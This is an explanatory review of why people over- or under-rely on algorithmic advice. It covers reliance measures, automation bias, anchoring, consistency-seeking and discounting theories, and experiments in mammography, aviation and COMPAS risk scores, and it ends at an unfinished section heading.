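# Why people over-rely or under-rely on AI advice, and how algorithmic assessments can make themselves true

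## Reliance on AI advice: the basic terms and measures

Doctors, loan officers and many other people now make decisions with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them. The recommendation is often right but sometimes wrong, so they have to decide in each case how much to rely on it. Reliance here means letting the recommendation determine or change one's own judgment. Researchers have studied it since the cockpit automation of the early 1990s, to learn why people rely too much in some cases and too little in others. Related research covers assessments that change the outcomes they were meant to predict.

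*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Each of 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms a category in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), in which 1 and 2 stand for benign findings and 4 and 5 for suspected cancer. Before deciding, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was a working AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. A wrong suggestion might be a 4 for an image that deserved a 2. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists had worked for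 more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong.

This was a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions. The 12 wrong categories were planted errors, which the experimenters inserted to see who would follow them. No real AI took part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study therefore measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice, and that its figures do not carry over directly to clinical practice. The error rate, 12 in 40, was also high.

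If the radiologist would have written 2 on her own, she has over-relied on the advice, because she followed it when her own judgment, or a check, would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved the answer. She would have under-relied if the image had deserved a 4, the AI had correctly suggested 4, and she had stuck with 2.

Several explanations fit her 4 equally well. Her judgment may have shifted toward the number she had seen, as judgments tend to do (anchoring). She may have relied on the output instead of examining the image herself (automation bias). Or she may already have begun to suspect something and interpreted the suggestion to fit (consistency-seeking, which overlaps with confirmation bias). Algorithm aversion, which leads people to under-rely on advice, is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better. It appears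 especially after people have seen the algorithm err.

### Judging twice

Dratsch and colleagues' readers already had the suggestion on the screen when they gave their ratings, but in most experiments on reliance, participants first answer without help. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found a version of this design in 20.

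Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used it with photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. Online participants estimated the number of people and rated their confidence. They then saw another number, labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. After being reminded of their first answer, they estimated again. No algorithm produced the advice here either. In the first two experiments, the advice was the true count under both labels, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the label.

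For numerical answers like these, the usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 40, sees advice of 60, and ends at 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

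The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bogert and colleagues drop those answers. It can take extreme values when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 63 scores 2.5. The researchers therefore also discard values above 2 or below −1. Their printed formula takes absolute values, so someone who saw advice of 60 and moved away from it, from 40 to 30, would score 0.5, the same as someone who moved from 40 to 50. The cut-off at −1 makes sense only if the sign is kept. A mean of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it may come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice or from one in which half the people adopt it and half ignore it.

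Weight on advice measures how much people rely on advice, not whether they should. The participant who moved from 40 to 50 under-relied if the true number is 60, but over-relied if it is 40, because her first estimate was already right. In the first two crowd experiments, the advice was always exact, so any weight below 1 reduced accuracy. In the third, Bogert and colleagues gave advice that was double the true number for half the pictures, and a low weight was often better for those pictures.

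### Yes-or-no decisions

When the only answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", a person cannot move part of the way toward the AI's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) sort such decisions by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI's advice was right, and what the person then did.

| Person's first judgment | AI's advice | Person keeps the first judgment | Person switches |
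|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct, but no evidence of reliance | Wrong, against the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | **Over-reliance** |
| Wrong | Right | **Under-reliance** | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, but no evidence of reliance | Correct, against the advice |

In this scheme, over-reliance means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means failing to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI initially agree. If the person keeps the shared answer, researchers can't tell whether she relied on herself or on the AI. If she changes it, she isn't following the AI's advice.

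The scheme yields two rates. The first is how often people switch to the advice when their first judgment was wrong and the advice is correct. The second is how often people keep their first judgment when it was right and the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measured both by asking each participant to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier than today's language models. It was right 86% of the time in general, but the experimenters picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

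Among the 100 participants who saw the advice without any explanation, those whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice only 29.6% of the time, so they under-relied in about 70% of those cases. Those whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time and over-relied in the other 28%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 55.5% to 53.9%, because the gains and losses nearly offset each other. As a rough calculation, assume that participants did equally well on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong. In 100 reviews, they would start right against a wrong AI about 28 times and lose eight of those answers. They would start wrong against a correct AI about 22 times and gain six or seven. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss both effects.

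Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, while another ten counted any final answer that followed wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake beforehand. The other two sorted all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable. The table also assumes that there are only two options. On a scale like BI-RADS, the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, and switching to the AI's answer then replaces one error with another.

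### Acting on a wrong output, missing what it leaves out

An automated system can also mislead people when it gives no warning. Research on cockpit automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map in a simulated flight. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it.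 They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Although the aid caused these errors, the group using it did better overall, with about 89 correct responses to the 100 events against 84.

The medical counterpart of the unannounced event is a tumour that detection software fails to mark. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied the mammography software of that period and warned against attributing every such miss to over-reliance. Software that marks many harmless spots takes up a reader's time and attention, so she may not finish searching the image and may miss the tumour without having followed the software. In their case study, readers made additional errors with the software even though they said they distrusted it.

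Automation bias also requires that the person could have consulted evidence contradicting the system, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx define it in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026). They call the bias weak when the operator never looks at that evidence, and strong when the operator sees it but follows the system anyway. By this definition, a pilot who obeys a faulty instruction that no instrument contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

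### Why agreement does not show reliance

Agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final judgment matches the AI's, is the easiest measure to collect. It is weak evidence of reliance on its own, because two competent judges will often agree without any contact. If a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the doctor never sees the AI's advice.

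Even agreement with a wrong AI answer doesn't prove that someone relied on it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study in breast imaging, scored radiology residents as showing automation bias whenever their answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, so its count may include such mistakes. This matters more when people often err alone, as they did in a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues recount. An automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who used it complied. But 25% of those with a traditional checklist shut down the same engine, so perhaps a third of the errors made with the automated checklist would have happened without it.

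Experimenters can settle the question by having the same people judge with and without the advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did this with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when they worked alone and 7 of 30 when they saw the mark. The judge-advisor design makes a similar comparison within each case. However, de Brito Duarte and Campos noted in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that the first answer can itself become an anchor, which people may hold to more firmly than they would in ordinary work. Outside the laboratory, there may be no first answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), an analysis of students' conversations with ChatGPT, makes this point about learners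 who consult the system before forming a view.

People can switch to an AI's answer for different reasons, which a record of the switch alone doesn't show. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and then reassessed. When they changed a category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. A resident who looks again and finds a lesion has relied on the AI, since its output changed the judgment, but has also weighed the evidence. Deferring to the AI without that second look is much closer to automation bias.

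### Predictions that make themselves true

All of these measures assume that the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone decides, as with whether a mammogram shows a tumour. This assumption is less secure for forecasts, because people act on them and can change the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit.

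Merton kept the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that are false to begin with. In the broader sense, a self-fulfilling prediction is any prediction that helps to bring about the outcome it forecasts, such as a poor prognosis that leads doctors to withhold treatment. The prognosis affects the outcome because the doctors rely on it. Their reliance also makes the error hard to detect afterwards, because the usual tests of a predictive model compare its scores with outcomes that the scores may have helped to produce. Those tests are discrimination (how well the scores separate people who have the outcome from those who do not) and calibration (how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies).

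## Theories of why people follow or discount advice

Anchoring, automation bias and consistency-seeking could each explain why the radiologist wrote 4 instead of 2, and psychologists have at least one theory of each. They have another theory for the opposite case, in which she sticks to her own answer and ignores good advice. Most of these theories predate modern AI, and several come from experiments that had no adviser.

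### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune being spun. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

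They explained this as insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts from the number at hand, adjusts it in the direction that seems right, and stops too soon. The starting point can also come from the person's own partial calculation. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and the early products are smaller in the ascending version.

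Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, proposed that people adjust too little from a starting value because they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a doctor finds any risk between 10% and 20% plausible for her patient. She would adjust down to 20% if an AI showed her 40%, and up to 10% if it showed her 2%. Epley and Gilovich tested this with starting points that people supply themselves. For example, someone asked at what temperature water boils on Mount Everest may start from 100°C.

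If the AI shows 15%, however, the figure is already inside the doctor's range and she has nothing to adjust. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that anchoring also happens in such cases. In an earlier experiment on house prices, anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although all were believable prices. This objection matters for AI because its advice is usually believable.

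Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective recall, which they called "selective accessibility". Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles tests the possibility that it is about that long, perhaps by picturing the whole north-south extent of the United States. If the number is 200 miles, picturing Louisiana is enough. The facts that come to mind during this test fit the anchor, and they are still easy to recall when the person then estimates the length. On this account, a radiologist who sees a suggested 4 would look for the features expected of a 4, and those features would then weigh most in her decision.

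To test the idea, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given height, which was 150 metres for some and 25 metres for others. The students then estimated either its height or its width. Height estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one, but width estimates were only 0.24 standard deviations higher. A bare number should have influenced the width estimates as well, so the result suggests that facts about height were responsible, though there were only eight students in each condition.

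Later tests have not supported this theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using an earlier test meant to detect selective recall, and a fifth using a different method. None found evidence of it. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective accessibility as falsified. Harris and colleagues were more cautious. They judged that some of the earlier tests relied on questionable theory, which weakens the earlier support for the idea but does not refute it.

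### Anchoring as a sensible use of effort

*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) argues that anchoring, which both earlier accounts treat as a mistake, may be the best that a mind with limited time can do. Its method, resource-rational analysis, is to work out which way of thinking gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes.

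Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, worked this out for numerical estimates. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. She compares how probable the old and new values are, given what she knows, and then accepts or rejects the change. Repeated often enough, these steps produce an estimate that no longer depends on the starting point. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps is the one that minimises

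(number of steps × cost of a step) + expected cost of the remaining error

A simplified example shows why this leaves a bias. Say the anchor is 40 points off, each step halves the remaining error, a point of error costs 1 and a step costs 4. The total cost after zero, one, two, three and four steps is 40, 24, 18, 17 and 18.5. The best choice is to stop after three steps, with the estimate still 5 points off in the direction of the anchor. If a step costs 8, it is best to stop after two, with 10 points left. The first steps remove most of the error, and the later ones are not worth their price. (In the actual model, a step can also go the wrong way.)

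Lieder and colleagues add that outside the laboratory it is reasonable to start from a number somebody mentions, because people usually mention numbers for a reason. There is normally a reason behind an AI's estimate too, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune.

The theory predicts that people will adjust more when errors matter more, and less when time matters more. The evidence is mixed. In earlier studies that Lieder and colleagues review, paying people for accuracy reduced the bias when they had produced their own starting point, but usually not when the experimenter had provided it. One set of experiments suggested that incentives help only people who know in which direction to adjust. In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) varied how much errors and time mattered in two experiments and found the predicted pattern for both kinds of starting point.

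Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, and limiting the time to answer did not strengthen anchoring in any of them. The combined correlation was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Anchoring itself was weak or absent in two of the studies, so the other two provide most of the evidence. In the larger of those, 368 people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. People with a seven-second limit answered in about 4 seconds on average and people without one in about 10, yet the anchor influenced both groups equally.

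This counts against any theory in which people move steadily away from an anchor until time runs out. It is weaker evidence about advice because, as Röseler and colleagues point out, the anchor in that study appeared as another participant's answer, and people may have discounted it by the same amount whether or not they were in a hurry. They also doubt that the experiments of Lieder and colleagues, which departed a good deal from the usual procedure, measured anchoring at all. Harris and Speekenbrink (2023) note in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* that several processes might produce anchoring effects, possibly at the same time.

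### Automation bias

Anchoring theories address how a number already in mind affects a person's estimate, while theories of automation bias address whether the person examines the evidence at all. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, described it as a mental shortcut.

Saving effort is the simplest motive. Checking an AI's output is worthwhile if

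chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error

exceeds the cost of the check. Take a check that needs three minutes and catches half of all errors, where an error that slips through takes 100 minutes to put right. If the AI errs once in five cases, the check saves ten minutes on average and is worth doing. If the AI errs once in 50 cases, it saves one minute and isn't. People who economise in this way will check the best systems least. The policy can be sensible for someone who bears both costs, but in a hospital the doctor spends the three minutes and the patient suffers from the error.

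People may also follow an aid because they regard it as an authority. They assume it has better data or methods than they do, so when it disagrees with the instruments, they suspect the instruments or their own reading of them. A person who is saving effort does not look at the contrary evidence, whereas one who defers to authority may look at it and follow the aid anyway. These cases correspond roughly to the weak and strong forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. Mosier and Skitka also suggested that people treat the aid as a team member and feel less responsible for the result, much as they may work less hard in a group.

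The third explanation is attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In an influential 1993 simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated engine system while steering and managing fuel. Many missed the system's failures, especially when it had been consistently reliable. People whose only task was to watch the engine system caught most of the failures.

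Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which a long run without trouble leads the operator to shift attention away from the system. She then notices fewer of its errors, which makes it seem even more reliable. The loop lasts until an error becomes too obvious to miss. They also stress that a person can look straight at a contradictory reading and not take it in. This makes strong automation bias hard to interpret, because an operator who looked at the evidence and still followed the machine may have deferred to it, or may never have processed the evidence. Experts were vulnerable too, and practice alone did not remove the problem.

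### Consistency-seeking

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs contradict each other or their actions, and that they relieve it by changing whichever belief or action is easiest to change. A doctor who has written "pneumonia" in the record and then sees an AI suggest heart failure faces such a conflict. She can reopen the diagnosis or decide that the AI is unreliable. The second is easier once she has committed herself, and easier still if colleagues know what she wrote.

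Dissonance in this sense usually follows a decision. J. Edward Russo and colleagues showed that something similar begins earlier, and called it predecisional distortion. In their basic experiment, from the late 1990s, people choose between two options, such as two products, and read about them one attribute at a time. The researchers write each attribute to favour neither option, and confirm this with other people, who rate it without having to choose. After each attribute, the participants rate which option it favours, name the option currently ahead and say how confident they are.

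On a scale from 1 (strongly favours option A) to 9 (strongly favours option B), a neutral attribute should score 5. If a participant leaning toward B gives it a 6, or one leaning toward A gives it a 4, the distortion is one point. Such distortion appears regularly, even though participants have not committed to either option. It also grows, because misreading one attribute makes participants more confident in the option they favour, and they then distort the next attribute more.

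Bayesian reasoning allows a person to start with an opinion. She multiplies her current odds by the strength of the new evidence, and her opinion should not affect how strong she judges that evidence to be. If she gives odds of 3 to 1 (75%) that a lump is benign and then learns four facts that favour neither diagnosis, her odds should stay at 3 to 1. If she reads each fact as favouring "benign" by 1.5 to 1, her odds rise to about 15 to 1 (94%).

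The order of the information therefore matters. In 2006, Russo, Carlson and Meloy had people choose between disguised versions of options those people had ranked earlier. Starting with an attribute that favoured the lower-ranked option led many of them to choose it, with as much confidence as people who chose the higher-ranked one. People do not seem to notice the distortion, since their reports of how biased they were have generally not matched what researchers measured.

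Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak offered a more general model, in which evidence and conclusions adjust to each other. They treat a judgment as a network of pieces of evidence and possible conclusions, with positive links between those that fit together and negative links between those that conflict. Influence runs both ways along each link, so when one conclusion gains a small advantage, it strengthens the evidence that fits it and weakens the evidence that doesn't, which increases its advantage. By the time the network stops changing much, a close case can look one-sided.

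Holyoak and Simon tested this in 1999 with a legal dispute. Participants rated a set of arguments, half of which supported one verdict and half the other. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to support whichever one they chose. Later experiments by Simon and colleagues found such shifts before the final decision, and even among people who had no decision to make, so dissonance after a commitment cannot explain them. The model also covers more than Russo's, because it applies to evidence the person has already evaluated as well as evidence still to come.

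All three theories imply that the same tendency can make people over-rely or under-rely on AI advice, depending on whether they see the advice before or after forming an opinion. If they see the AI's answer first, they may come to favor it and interpret the case to fit it. If they form their own opinion first, they interpret the advice to fit that opinion.

Some resistance to contrary advice is reasonable, though. When an AI contradicts a diagnosis for which a doctor has strong evidence, she learns something about the AI as well as the patient, because an adviser that gives implausible advice is probably less accurate than she thought. Her response is consistency-seeking only if she lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy by more than her evidence justifies.

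### Discounting

People also give too little weight to advice when they have no theory to defend. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger studied this in 2000 with human advisers and named it egocentric discounting. Participants in their judge-advisor experiments typically stayed closer to their first estimates than the quality of the advice warranted.

Yaniv and Kleinberger argued that people discount advice because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. A person reconsidering an estimate can recall the facts and steps that led to it, but the adviser's answer comes with few reasons or none. Her own answer therefore seems better supported, even when the adviser knows more. An AI that displays only a category or a percentage is an extreme case, because it gives no reasons at all. If this explanation is right, people should give advice more weight when they can see the reasons for it,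 or when they have few reasons of their own.

The cost of discounting is easy to calculate for numerical estimates. Assume that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If *w* is the weight on advice, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

(1 − *w*)² × own squared error + *w*² × adviser's squared error

Giving advice a weight of only 0.3 adds little error when the adviser and the person are equally good judges, but much more when the adviser is much better. If each has an expected squared error of 1, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the error to 0.5. A weight of 0.3 gives 0.58, which is only slightly worse and still far better than ignoring the advice. If the adviser's typical error is instead half the person's, the adviser's squared error is 0.25. The best weight is then 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20,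 while a weight of 0.3 leaves it at 0.51.

A person's first estimate might instead act as an anchor, pulling the second toward it. If so, a first number should have this effect even if it came from a stranger or the spin of a wheel, whereas if privileged access is responsible, only an estimate that the person reasoned out herself should have it.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that participants quickly formed an opinion of an adviser and revised it unevenly. A good reputation may be easier for an adviser to lose than to gain. Algorithm aversion after a visible error resembles this pattern, but the pattern would not explain any additional distrust specific to machines.

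### The rational benchmark

All these theories describe departures from good judgment, so they need a standard of what good judgment would do. Consider a yes-or-no question on which "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A person answers such questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and on this question they disagree. Exactly one of them is right:

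- The AI is right and the person wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255.
- The person is right and the AI wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105.

The person and the AI disagree with probability 0.255 + 0.105 = 0.360. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability 0.255 / 0.360, or about 71%, so the person should switch to its answer. If the AI is right only 58% of the time overall, the probability that only the AI is right falls to 0.174, and the probability that only the person is right rises to 0.294. The AI is then right in about 37% of disagreements, and she should keep her answer.

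Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told online workers that a simple statistical model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class, then gave them advice that was 58% accurate. When workers followed the model's errors, the researchers called it anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that the workers were using the information they had. Assuming workers were 70% accurate on their own, they would have been right to switch to the model's answer if it were 85% accurate but wrong to switch at 58%, so deception can make a sound rule look like a bias. Collins also argues that when an AI really is better than people, they usually err by moving too far from its answer.

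The result depends on each assumption in the calculation. For example, if the person is unusually sure in this case, and people that sure are right 90% of the time, the AI's chance of being right when the two disagree falls from 71% to about 39%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide for someone who can tell her easy cases from her hard ones.

If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, they disagree less often, but the AI deserves more trust when they do. For example, they might disagree in 25% of cases, with the AI right in 20% and the person in 5%. The AI's overall accuracy is still 85% and the person's is still 70%, but the AI is now right in 80% of their disagreements.

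Unequal starting odds change the answer most. Suppose one in 100 women screened has cancer, and the accuracies of 70% and 85% are the same for women with and without it. If the AI reports cancer and the radiologist does not, the probability that the woman has cancer is only 2.4%. That may still justify another test, because a missed cancer is so harmful, but it doesn't justify believing the AI. If the AI reports no cancer and the radiologist reports cancer, the AI is right 99.6% of the time.

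### Two ways to lose accuracy

The benchmark shows a problem with counting over-reliance case by case. In 1,000 decisions with the 85% AI, the person disagrees with it 360 times. If she switches to its answer every time, she gets 850 answers right instead of 700, which is the best she can do unless she can tell who is right in a given case. But she also gives up a correct answer all 105 times that she was right and the AI was wrong, and each of those switches counts as over-reliance under the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues.

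Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, her first answer and the AI's, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. By their definition, she over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

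The comparison uses four scores, which can be points, money or correct answers:

- The **baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.
- The **benchmark** is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- The **actual score** is what the person achieved.

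The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. ("Discrimination" here refers to the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, not to a predictive model's scores.) They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

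A person and an AI might disagree about 100 scans, 50 sharp and 50 blurred. If the AI is right about 45 of the sharp scans and 15 of the blurred ones, and the person is right about the rest, always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, the baseline. Following the AI on the sharp scans and the person on the blurred ones gives 45 + 35 = 80, the benchmark, so combining their judgments can add 20 correct answers.

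| | Reader who follows the AI in 70 cases | Reader who follows the AI in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score, if she picks the cases at random | 54 | 50 |
| Constrained benchmark | 72 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4 | (80 − 80) / 20 = 0 |
| Discrimination loss | (72 − 54) / 20 = 0.9 | (80 − 50) / 20 = 1.5 |

The reader who follows the AI in 50 cases has exactly the ideal reliance level, but she does worse than the other reader. Urging the other reader to trust the AI less would lower that reader's score, unless she also learned to check whether the scan was blurred.

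Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI so much better than they were that even the ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on the AI alone by using their opinions.

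To use this method, researchers must know what each person would have answered alone and how good the advice was in each kind of case. When every case is different, they have little data on how good the advice was in each kind. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume that the ideal decision-maker knew the observed answers, which gives her something close to hindsight and sets a very high standard. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together instead.

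### Predictions that separate the theories

A low reliance loss and a high discrimination loss show where people lost accuracy, but not which psychological mechanism was responsible. Most of the mechanisms can produce the same wrong answer, so an experiment can distinguish them only by testing a case where they predict different results.

| Theory | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Once a number is absurd, making it more absurd changes nothing, because people still stop at the same edge of their plausible range. |
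| Selective recall | The number changes which facts come to mind, and its influence fades when the estimate concerns a different quantity. |
| Rational use of effort | With the same evidence in view, estimates stay closer to the anchor as thinking time becomes more costly, and move further from it as errors do. |
| Automation bias from saved effort | People consult less evidence when checking takes more work, and those who do check usually catch the error. |
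| Automation bias from authority | People follow the machine even after they have seen and understood the contrary evidence, and would not follow the same advice from a less respected source. |
| Automation bias from diverted attention | Adding an unrelated task increases missed errors, even if the aid, the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same. |
| Cognitive dissonance | People begin to reinterpret the evidence after they commit to an answer, and do so more when the commitment is public. |
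| Predecisional distortion | People read neutral new information as support for whichever option is ahead, before any commitment. |
| Coherence between evidence and conclusion | People also revise their view of evidence they had already evaluated, including evidence unrelated to the new information. |
| Egocentric discounting | People give advice more weight when they can see the adviser's reasons or have few of their own, even if its accuracy is unchanged. |
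| Rational updating | Weight on advice follows the adviser's known accuracy, and a number that people know to be random has no effect. |

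## Laboratory experiments with the general public

Few experiments on AI advice compare these theories directly. Most measure how often students or online workers follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The researchers decide beforehand how often the advice will be right, which limits what they can find, because nobody can over-rely on advice that is always right or under-rely on advice that is always wrong.

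### Flight aids and risk scores

Much of this research goes back to the simulated flight in which an automated aid failed on 12 of 100 events. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. But the aid did harm only where it failed, and according to Skitka's report to NASA, the students who had it did better over all 100 events. The trade press reacted to the reported harm with alarm, as in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

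In that report, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 95% of the events it handled properly and 47% of those on which it failed, while students without it were right 84% of the time. If those rates stayed fixed, students would have been better off without the aid once it failed on more than roughly 22% of events. The researchers could therefore have made the same aid look helpful or harmful overall by changing the number of failures.

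In 2019, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested the influence of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. Online workers read descriptions of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS gets about 65% of such predictions right. Workers who did not see its scores were right 54.2% of the time, and those who did were right 51.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying the program would have raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But the description of COMPAS they read did not give its accuracy, so they had little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

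In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered the scores by three points for some workers and raised them by three points for others, up to the scale's maximum of 10. Workers who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and those who saw the raised scores rated it at 5.96. The two sets of scores differed by six points at most, so the difference in average ratings was at least a third as large, and the scores clearly influenced the workers. The scores may have had so little effect on accuracy in the first experiment because a rating can shift by a point or two without changing the yes-or-no prediction.

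Vaccaro and Waldo described this influence as anchoring. But a risk score, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries information, so someone who uses it sensibly will also give higher ratings when the score is higher. To demonstrate a bias, the researchers would have had to show that the workers shifted their ratings more than the score's accuracy justified.

### An AI less accurate than promised

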